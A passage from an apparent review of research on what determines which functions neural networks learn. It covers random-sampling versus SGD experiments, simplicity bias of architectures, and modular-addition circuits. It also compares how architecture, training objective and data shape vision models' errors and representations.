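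Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted all 16 images. SGD improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were no different from those trained from an ordinary initialisation. Functions that generalise this well must therefore take up only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for this task.

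How much the architecture contributes depends on the measure used. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so random sampling achieves roughly 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing. But SGD makes almost four fifths fewer mistakes than random sampling, with an error rate of 3.7% compared with 17.2%. Even equal accuracy would not have shown that the two methods find the same functions.

### Width and depth

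Peleg and Hein used the same method to test whether the benefit of a larger network comes from its architecture or its optimiser. They varied the width and depth of a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. As the networks got wider, SGD's test accuracy rose, but the accuracy of random sampling stayed nearly the same, as did the chance that a random network would fit the training data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which reached larger margins in wider networks.

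Chiang and colleagues concluded that wider random networks generalise better. The two studies disagree partly because they normalise the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divide a network's scores by the product of its layers' sizes, while Peleg and Hein divide them by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image. Among random networks whose normalised loss falls in the same band, wider ones generalise better under the first method but worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their conclusion on plain average accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

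Extra depth had the opposite effect. Random networks always did worse with more layers, and networks trained with SGD did worse or stayed the same. Because both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and deeper networks often do better with plenty of data.

This split probably does not hold in general. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that wider random networks were 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate in five of six comparisons, and that extra depth had mixed effects. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, random sampling provably gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

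### Beyond a few dozen images

Guess and check only works on tiny datasets. A network that answered at random would fit 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 images would take about 10³⁰ tries. Real networks need fewer tries than this, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of images.

For larger problems, researchers estimate volumes indirectly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the region around a trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. The paper compares the probability of landing in one such region at random to that of picking a specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. It also finds that the region is smaller for networks that memorise their training data than for networks that generalise.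 This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all good and all bad networks, which also depends on how many such regions there are.

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy when every weight is either 1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through weight space, changing a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate for each combination. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the algorithm tends to reject moves towards combinations with high estimates, so the walk also reaches rare ones. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

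The table shows test accuracy on ten-digit MNIST for the basic network. The random column gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The trained networks used Adam, with gradients computed on small batches or on the whole training set.

| Training images | Random | Trained, small batches | Trained, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
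| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The advantage of small-batch training fell from 17 to 27 points with 30 images to 7 to 12 points with 600, across three architectures and two datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used larger datasets. Yang and colleagues estimated the most common test performance among networks with low training loss and found that it matched or beat SGD's on four tasks. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the high-entropy advantage is larger in narrower networks.

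The trend is less clear than the first and last rows suggest. Between 300 and 600 images, the advantage of small-batch training grew in three of the six cases. Gaps measured in percentage points also tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch networks with 30 images, but 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, this ratio fell. So random networks improve greatly with more data, but we can't yet conclude that the optimiser stops mattering.

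The volume hypothesis also has to explain why small training sets give worse networks. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised much better after training on 400 images than after training on a few. The better weights would have fitted the small set too, but SGD did not find them. The hypothesis suggests that such weights fill only a small part of the volume that fits the small dataset, an explanation that Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) discuss in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*.

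### Why random networks generalise at all

Random weights produce some functions more often than others. Take a single unit that outputs "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive, where the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and w₁, w₂ and c are each −1, 0 or 1. The 27 possible settings of the weights produce only 13 different functions. Twelve settings always output "no", four always output "yes", and each of the other eleven functions comes from just one setting.

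If the only training example has the answer "yes" for (0, 0), nine settings fit it, and six of those also give "yes" for (1, 0). A unit fitted by guess and check is therefore more likely to answer "yes" than "no" for (1, 0), which was not in the training data, even though no optimiser is used.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that large networks have a similar bias towards simple functions. As Pakman and colleagues summarise it, the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues went further, arguing that SGD behaves much like random sampling and that most of the bias therefore comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks.

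Pakman and colleagues consider this simplicity bias the more basic explanation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the task, so saying that good solutions fill a large volume nearly restates what needs explaining. A preference for simple functions exists before anyone chooses a task, and it helps when the right function is simple.

There is also a proof that random sampling can generalise. Suppose a small network with w units per layer computes the right function, and we sample a large one with W units per layer and D layers. The large network computes the same function if w units in each layer reproduce the small network and the rest have no effect on them. This requires particular values only for the weights leading into those w units, about wWD in total, and the other weights can take almost any value. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 100,000 constrained weights out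 of about 10 million.

If each constrained weight has to fall within a fraction 1/q of its range, a random network is a copy with probability of about q^(−wWD). A network that gets a share ε of new inputs wrong fits n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). Bad networks therefore become rarer than good copies once ε is larger than about

wWD log q / n

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a result of this kind for weights restricted to a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to continuous weights. The continuous case is harder because exact copies have zero volume, so the proof needs copies that still work when every weight changes slightly. Their bound also allows for some wrong training labels.

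The theorem explains why a large architecture need not overfit badly, even with what Madhow and Wang call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. In the example, however, the bound is uninformative without well over 100,000 training examples, so it can't explain results from 16 images. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error of random networks, so gradient training may still do better.

### Each architecture's preferred complexity

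Not all architectures are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks with two inputs, computed each network's output over a grid of points, and treated the result as a greyscale image. They measured complexity by breaking the image down into waves and averaging the waves' frequencies, weighted by strength. For example, a wave of frequency 1 with strength 3 and a wave of frequency 5 with strength 1 give a complexity of (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2. Two other measures, one based on how far a file of the outputs can be compressed, gave similar rankings.

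With randomly sampled weights, ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple images, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation lowered complexity, while multiplying activations together raised it. Width made no difference. A ReLU network can still represent complex functions, but they require precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

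Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preferred frequency. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice. They could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check results when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, but not when they used this network instead of the original one. The success of guess and check therefore depends on the architecture and not on the choice between these two losses.

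The preference remains visible after gradient training. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers and had to answer based on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the right answer alternates as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised only for the divisor 10. For 7 and 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions if the constant factor in front of the activation had the right size.

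Another task tests more directly which function a network learns when several fit equally well. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and in training both the digit and the colour predicted the label. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, a small factor in front of the activation led the network to rely on the colour, the simpler feature. A medium factor helped it learn the digit, and a large one made it worse at this again. The data, loss and optimiser stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the architecture can determine which of two useful features a network relies on.

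Teney and colleagues tested whether trained networks are simple only because they start out simple. They started gradient descent from weights that already computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones. Training still did not lead to a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture shapes both the functions computed with random weights and those learned by training.

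They found a similar pattern in an untrained GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI. Given one random token, it generated fairly repetitive sequences, and changing the activation functions made the sequences more or less repetitive. But most of these experiments used small networks, and a single complexity score doesn't capture much of the difference between activation functions. Some activation functions failed on the remainder task at every setting of the factor.

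### Clocks and pizzas

Architecture can also affect how a network computes the same answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way. Two networks that get all 3,481 possible pairs right give the same answers, but they can still differ in their confidence and internal steps.

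Both kinds of network in the study learned to place the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" solution, the network adds the two angles and reads off the result. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Standard attention can perform that multiplication. In the "pizza" solution, the network averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, and the line through it and the centre indicates the sum. This method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

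The two solutions give a candidate answer c different scores:

- clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

where θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor makes the pizza solution less confident when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average to the exact centre, although their sums are different. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

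Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally, and the clock pattern in one with ordinary attention. The first network measured 0.17 and the second 0.85 on a scale where low values mean that the correct answer's score depends strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, or changed the width, networks switched sharply between the two patterns.

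Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that these are not two algorithms. They cite earlier work by McCracken and colleagues, also from 2025, according to which fully connected networks and transformers all learn one divide-and-conquer method for this task. In the first layer after attention, each unit receives roughly cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are constants. If the two constants are equal, this sum is

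2 cos(θ(a − b)/2) × cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)

which already contains the pizza factor. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found this form in the supposed clock network as well. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of units, and the units responded most strongly when a and b were close. They conclude that the clock solution is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

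This is strong evidence that the first layers work alike. But Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference in the output scores, and later layers may use similar first layers in different ways. Changing the attention seems to have altered the networks' confidence more than their basic method. The architecture still mattered in the new analysis, since a fully connected network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, needed four dimensions while the others needed two.

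### Passing one architecture's bias to another

A network can acquire some of the preferences of a different architecture through distillation, so architecture alone does not fix those preferences. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020), Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema paired convolutional teachers with fully connected students, and LSTM teachers with transformer students. The students acquired some of their teachers' accuracy and some of how those teachers generalised.

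Distillation can't separate a trained teacher's architectural bias from its knowledge, because the teacher has also learned from data. *Training the Untrainable* (2024), by Subramaniam and colleagues, comes closer to separating them. Their method adds a loss term that rewards a network for matching its internal representations to those of a second, frozen network, called the guide. A guide with random weights has learned nothing, but it could still pass on part of its architecture's bias.

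Both methods change only the loss and keep the student's architecture the same. The student could therefore express the better function all along, but ordinary training did not lead to it. The same preference can come from the architecture in one network and from the training procedure in another, much as a shared weight and an equal-steps optimiser led to the same function in the two-input example. A suitable loss can therefore override part of an architecture's bias.

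## Comparing architecture, objective and data across many models

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor and kept the rest fixed, so they can't show which factor matters most across the models people actually use. Several studies have addressed this by comparing dozens or even hundreds of models that differ in many ways at once, but their results conflict.

### A new loss formula or a new task

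When these studies compare objectives, they usually mean something much bigger than the choice between cross-entropy and squared error. Image models commonly have one of three kinds of training objective:

- In supervised learning, the network predicts a label that came with each image.
- In self-supervised learning, there are no labels. SimCLR matches two altered copies of the same photograph, while a masked autoencoder fills in hidden parts of an image.
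- In image-text learning, an image network and a text network learn together to match photographs with their captions. Two well-known examples are CLIP, from OpenAI, and ALIGN, from Google.

Changing the task doesn't require a new loss formula. Suppose a batch contains N photographs with their captions, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity the two networks assign to photograph i and caption j. CLIP's loss for photograph i is

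L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a temperature. This is softmax cross-entropy with captions in place of classes. (CLIP also adds the same loss in the other direction, from captions to photographs.) CLIP and an ordinary classifier thus share a formula but have different tasks, whereas the nine ImageNet objectives compared earlier had different formulas for one task.

Changing the training task changes which differences between images are useful to learn. A classifier doesn't need to tell two photographs of golden retrievers apart, but CLIP might if only one caption mentions a beach. Other parts of training also tend to change with the task. Captions usually come from a different dataset, and SimCLR uses stronger augmentation, which was enough to explain its greater shape bias in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

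### Which images the models get wrong

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) is the broadest comparison of outputs. It compares 82 models with one ResNet-50 and groups them by how they differ from it. The main comparison includes only models with about 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in quality have little effect. It measures error inconsistency, which is the share of images that exactly one of two models gets right, or 1 − c_obs in the formula for error consistency.

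| Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Models in the accuracy range | Error inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5% |
| Training settings, such as dropout or weight decay | 26 | 8.5%–11.3% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3%–14.7% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5%–12.8% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5%–23.0% |

ALIGN differed most from the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's error consistency (κ), which corrects for accuracy, is about 0.76 with its second seed and 0.37 with ALIGN. The ResNet-50 is 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but their mistakes differ enough that combining their predictions gives 83.4%. Combining the ResNet-50 with its second seed gives only 77.3%.

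A CLIP model also did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects, but worse on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found no such pattern by class when they compared the ResNet-50 with a different architecture trained on the same labels.

This is strong evidence that some training procedures lead to very different functions at equal accuracy, but much weaker evidence for the order of the rows. The categories are nested, as the paper acknowledges, because a new objective usually comes with a new architecture and new settings. The objective row contains only SimCLR and a small transformer trained to imitate another network. Both are within the range of the architecture row, and a transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels differed more from the ResNet-50 (14.7%) than either did.

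The three models above 15% all combine image-text learning with data from the web. Two of them, including ALIGN, also label each image by choosing the class name that best matches it, without any training on ImageNet's labels. When the researchers instead used those labels to fit a linear classifier to ALIGN's features, accuracy rose to 84.7%, error inconsistency fell to 16.8%, and κ rose to about 0.47. Some of the original difference therefore came from how ALIGN's features were turned into labels.

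The study's more accurate models suggest that new data may change a model's mistakes about as much with ordinary labels as with captions. BiT, which learned from labels on a much larger image collection, has a κ of about 0.51 with the ResNet-50. A large CLIP model, which learned from captions and has a fitted linear classifier, has a κ of about 0.48. The comparison is rough, since the two models also differ in architecture and κ corrects only partly for accuracy.

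Changing only the loss formula had a small effect. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing of 0.1 had an error inconsistency of 8.8%, barely above the 8.5% from changing only the random seed. With extreme smoothing of 0.8, it reached 11.3%, more than some changes of architecture produced, though accuracy fell to 74.3%.

### Paths through training

In a study of how predictions develop during training, architecture had a larger effect than the other factors tested. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, augmentation and seed, and recorded each network's predictions at about 70 points during training.

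To compare two networks on one image, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between their class probabilities p and q:

d = −log Σ √(p_c q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes. It is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.11 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Some networks train faster than others, so comparing them after the same number of epochs would be misleading. Mao and colleagues instead compared networks that had made equal progress from uniform guessing towards complete certainty in the right answers. Averaging the distance over images and over all levels of progress gives one number for each pair of training paths.

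The paths grouped mainly by architecture, with convolutional networks in one large group and fully connected networks and vision transformers in another. The optimiser and batch size had the next largest influence, though the optimiser mattered mostly in the convolutional networks. Weight decay and augmentation made little difference. But the paths also had much in common, and three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions.

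This grouping used training images and only networks that eventually classified all of those images correctly. Their final answers were therefore the same, and the distances reflect which images they learned first and how confident they were. On test images, the architectures were even easier to tell apart, and networks with the same architecture made largely the same mistakes. But augmentation produced two distinct paths each for fully connected networks and transformers, so regularisation mattered more than it had on the training images.

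The study compared models of unequal accuracy. The median test error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large ResNets, so their predictions had to differ a lot. The result supports ranking architecture above the optimiser for these networks, but it doesn't show how architecture compares with the objective, because the study didn't vary the loss function or the task.

### Similarity of representations

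Studies of hidden layers disagree about how the effects of architecture, objective and data compare. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of models on each dataset, then tested whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another.

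Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on flowers and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite images. All the scores are lower on satellite images, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, so the similarities are perfectly consistent. In the actual results, the correlation averaged 0.76 across all pairs of datasets. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. Architecture and model size had less effect.

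Image-text models were the most similar to one another, but self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities across datasets. The study therefore shows that the objective affects whether a comparison on one dataset carries over to others, which is a narrower claim than that the objective determines the representation. But when Ciernik and colleagues plotted the similarities directly for three datasets, the models grouped most clearly by objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size.

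The objective was closely tied to the training data. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, every model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k was supervised, and no image-text model had trained on either version of ImageNet. The researchers acknowledge that this could confound the analysis.

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, concluded the opposite, that architectural family is the primary predictor of similarity. They compared ResNets with transformers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using CKA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one representation to match another as closely as possible. The transformers formed a tight group even though some were trained with labels, some on images alone and some on images with text. This is evidence that a shared architecture can outweigh different objectives. However, none of the ResNets had a self-supervised or image-text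 objective, so the study can't show whether a ResNet trained like CLIP would resemble CLIP or other ResNets.

For models with different architectures, Sirikova and Chan also propose averaging each model's predicted probabilities over all inputs, then comparing the averages. These averages can match even when the models disagree on every input. If half the images are cats and half are dogs, a perfect classifier and one that is always wrong both average 50% for each class.

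In *MOSAIC* (2026), Chanda and Madiraju compared models that analyse microscope images of tissue. They took the average similarity of pairs of models that share a training objective and subtracted the average for pairs that don't, then did the same for architecture. They repeated this for six sets of images and seven similarity measures, making 42 comparisons for each factor. The effect of the objective was positive in all 42 and averaged 0.076. The effect of architecture was negative in seven and averaged 0.051.

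The 42 comparisons reuse the same models, so they are far from independent. One of those models, a ResNet-50, is both the only supervised model and the only pure convolutional network, so anything unusual about it contributes to both the objective effect and the architecture effect. On one of the two slide collections, these effects on CKA were nearly equal at every magnification. Chanda and Madiraju also ran a cleaner test on four models, all trained with a self-supervised objective. The only two with exactly the same architecture, Virchow and Virchow2, had a CKA about 0.2 lower than the average for the other pairs. A shared architecture therefore doesn't guarantee similar representations, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much architecture usually matters.

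*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-controlled comparison of architecture with objective. Its 35 models were all trained on ImageNet and included supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks and transformers. One common measure, which correlates the distances between images in two models, divided the models mainly into convolutional networks and transformers. When several measures were combined, the self-supervised models grouped together regardless of architecture, and self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets.

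The same models and images can support either architecture or training procedure as the answer, depending on the measure. The combined measure separated the groups much more sharply than any single measure, but some of that sharpness comes from the method, which strengthens links that several measures share. It also grouped two hybrid architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, with masked autoencoders, which fits neither a simple division by architecture nor one by objective.

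### Dimensions that recur across models

Another approach is to ask which parts of a representation many models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 22,248 photographs of objects were to one another in each of 162 models, and broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for pictures of food, and another for pictures with a certain texture. A dimension's universality is how closely it recurs in the other models, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54.

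Mahner and colleagues conclude that architecture, objective and training data do not explain universality. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet images, architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in average universality. This effect was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval reached 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible. The evidence on objectives is even less conclusive. In a comparison of SimCLR, CLIP and a combination of the two, all trained on the same data, the objective had an estimated effect of 38%, but the comparison included only nine models and the effect was not significant.

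The task did have a large effect in one of their comparisons, which used ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating geometry or removing noise. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality, with object and scene recognition scoring highest. So the task can matter even if, as they reasonably conclude, no single factor explains universality across all 162 models.

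Universality can also hide differences between groups of models. Suppose 81 convolutional networks all have a certain texture dimension and 81 transformers all have a certain shape dimension instead. Each dimension would recur in half the models, so both would have the same universality, even though architecture completely determines which one a network has.

### Whether capable models converge

All these differences may shrink as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that the representations of different networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Part of its evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even though one kind of model receives images and the other text.

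If this is right, architecture and training procedure matter mainly while models are weak. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this evidence comes from the way researchers measure similarity. Larger models have wider layers, which can inflate CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which rises by chance alone when there are more pairs.

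Their correction starts by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They recompute the best match after each of many shuffles, and find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score s so that τ becomes zero:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

A score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Negative results count as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. But a measure based on nearest neighbours had a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after the correction. For each input, this measure finds the ten most similar other inputs in each model and counts how many the two lists share.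 The overlap expected by chance is about 1%, whatever the width of the layers.

Shared neighbours are a weaker form of agreement than shared distances. If one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 30, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third input is much farther from the others in the second. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on neighbours and not on overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, since one compares the identity of neighbours and the other compares distances. The contrast between their results therefore doesn't establish on its own that convergence is only local. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes neighbour overlap as one of the weaker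 criteria for agreement, whereas the original hypothesis claims the strongest.

Some of the similarity may also come from what the models share before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 after training, and attributes much of the apparent convergence to shared architecture. Huh and colleagues also note that architectures and objectives for images and text are becoming more alike, which makes it harder to show that models converge regardless of their training.

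The results also depend on the images. Ciernik and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models tended to have similar representations on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, but many such pairs had quite different representations on ImageNet. Mahner and colleagues found that the most universal dimensions mostly reflected kinds of object, while the dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to that model's overall pattern of similarities.

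Most plausibly, good models come to agree on which objects belong together, but training can still matter a great deal. This agreement also doesn't ensure that they give the same answers. ALIGN and the ResNet-50 were equally accurate on ImageNet but made very different mistakes. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, but those models also had similar architectures and training.

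### Why the answers conflict

The studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because they don't answer the same question.

| Study | What it compares | Inputs | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | Which images models get right | ImageNet | Dataset, usually with objective |
| Mao and colleagues | Probabilities during training | Mainly CIFAR-10 | Architecture |
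| Ciernik and colleagues | Whether similarities carry over between datasets | 23 datasets | Objective |
| Sirikova and Chan | Representations | CIFAR-10 | Architecture |
| Chanda and Madiraju | Representations | Tissue images | Objective |
| Wu and colleagues | Representations | Mainly ImageNet | Depends on the measure |
| Mahner and colleagues | How widely dimensions recur | Object photographs | None |

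Only the first two compare outputs, so the others can't show which factor changes the function most. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CKA and error consistency were poorly correlated in their models.

The choice of inputs also matters. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so they become blurry when enlarged for networks trained on full-size photographs. The networks may then differ mainly in how they handle blur, and those differences could depend more on architecture than differences on sharp photographs do.

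Correlated factors are a more serious problem. Researchers who compare finished models are limited to the combinations of architecture, objective and data that other people chose. If nearly all image-text models use web data, an effect of the data will look like an effect of the objective. Architecture is also correlated with the training recipe, since transformers are usually trained with a different optimiser, augmentation and training length from ResNets. In the smaller ImageNet experiment by Mao and colleagues, for instance, the ResNets were trained using SGD with momentum and the transformer using a variant of Adam. Adding more models with the same combinations doesn't separate these effects.

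The measured effect of architecture, objective or data depends on how different the compared options are. In an invented example, pairs of models that differ only in seed disagree on 14% of inputs, pairs that differ only in architecture disagree on 16%, and pairs that differ only in objective (labels or captions) disagree on 20%. Subtracting the seed baseline leaves 2 points for architecture and 6 for objective, so the objective seems to matter three times as much. But if the experimenter had compared two loss formulas instead, the objective figure might have been 15%, which would leave only 1 point and make architecture seem more important.

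The effect of training data also depends on whether one compares two broad datasets or a broad one and a narrow one. Mahner and colleagues found that seven CLIP models trained on different large web datasets had nearly the same universality. But in a separate group of models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

### A factorial design

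To separate the effects of architecture, objective and data, an experimenter would have to train a model for every combination, a method called a factorial design. With two architectures (say a ResNet and a transformer of similar size), three objectives (labels, altered copies and captions), two datasets and five seeds, this takes 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 60 training runs. Every image would need both a label and a caption so that all three objectives could use the same images.

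The experimenter would also have to control what usually changes along with the objective. They could use the same augmentation in all runs or vary it as a separate factor. Each combination should get the same tuning budget, and an equivalence test should confirm that the models are about equally accurate. Since SimCLR doesn't produce class labels, the experimenter could fit the same kind of linear classifier to every network's features. To separate the effect of the loss formula from that of the task, they could train some of the supervised networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

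With all combinations available, the differences can be divided up exactly. Write f_ao for the average output of networks with architecture a and objective o on a given dataset. Then

f_ao = μ + α_a + β_o + γ_ao

where μ is the overall average, α_a is the effect of the architecture, β_o is the effect of the objective, and γ_ao is the interaction, meaning whatever the two separate effects don't explain. In a balanced design, the average squared sizes of the three effects add up to the average squared distance from μ.

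For example, take two architectures and two objectives, with these invented average probabilities that one image shows a cat:

| | Labels | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Transformer | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The overall average is 0.5. The architectures average 0.4 and 0.6, so their effects are −0.1 and 0.1. The objectives average 0.25 and 0.75, so their effects are −0.25 and 0.25. The remaining interaction is 0.05 or −0.05 in each cell. The squared effects are 0.01 for architecture, 0.0625 for the objective and 0.0025 for the interaction, and they sum to 0.075. The objective therefore accounts for 83% of the systematic difference on this image, and architecture for 13%.

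A real analysis would average these squares over many images and allow for seed noise, because averaging five runs still leaves a fifth of the variance between runs. If the interaction were large, each factor's share would depend on the level of the other factor.

The study by Wu and colleagues comes closest to this design, crossing architecture with supervised and self-supervised training on one dataset, but it doesn't cover image-text learning or compare the models' answers. A full version would be expensive, because image-text learning generally needs a great many captioned images to work well.

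The ranking would depend less on the particular options chosen if the experiment included both a mild and a drastic change to each factor. The experimenter might compare a ResNet with both a slightly different convolutional network and a transformer, and plain cross-entropy with both label-smoothed cross-entropy and CLIP's objective.

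## Training choices in language models

In the image experiments, two networks counted as tied when they had the same test accuracy. For language models, researchers mostly use loss on held-out text instead, meaning text kept out of training. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The held-out loss is the average of −log p on the held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.61 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2.61), or about 7%, and lowering the loss by 0.01 multiplies this probability by about 1.01.

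Two models with the same average loss over millions of tokens can have opposite strengths, such as one predicting code better and the other predicting recipes better. Developers also usually fine-tune a pretrained model before people use it, and they can't tell from its loss how its weights will respond to more training.

In the earlier two-input model, the weights (2, 4) and (0, 5) both fit the original data perfectly, where b is twice a and the right answer is 10a. If we fine-tune both versions on one new example, a = 1 and b = 0 with the answer 3, gradient descent changes only the first weight because b is zero. The weights end at (3, 4) and (3, 5), and both versions get the new example right. On the original data, however, the first now outputs 11a and the second 13a, so fine-tuning caused three times as much error in the version that started at (0, 5).

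### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, first made this point for language models that share an architecture; earlier work had found it for models with different architectures. They generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss (3.196 for one of their grammars). They pretrained a transformer with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens, then trained another with an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without raising its pretraining loss. Finally, they trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers to recover parts of each sentence's grammatical structure.

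| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
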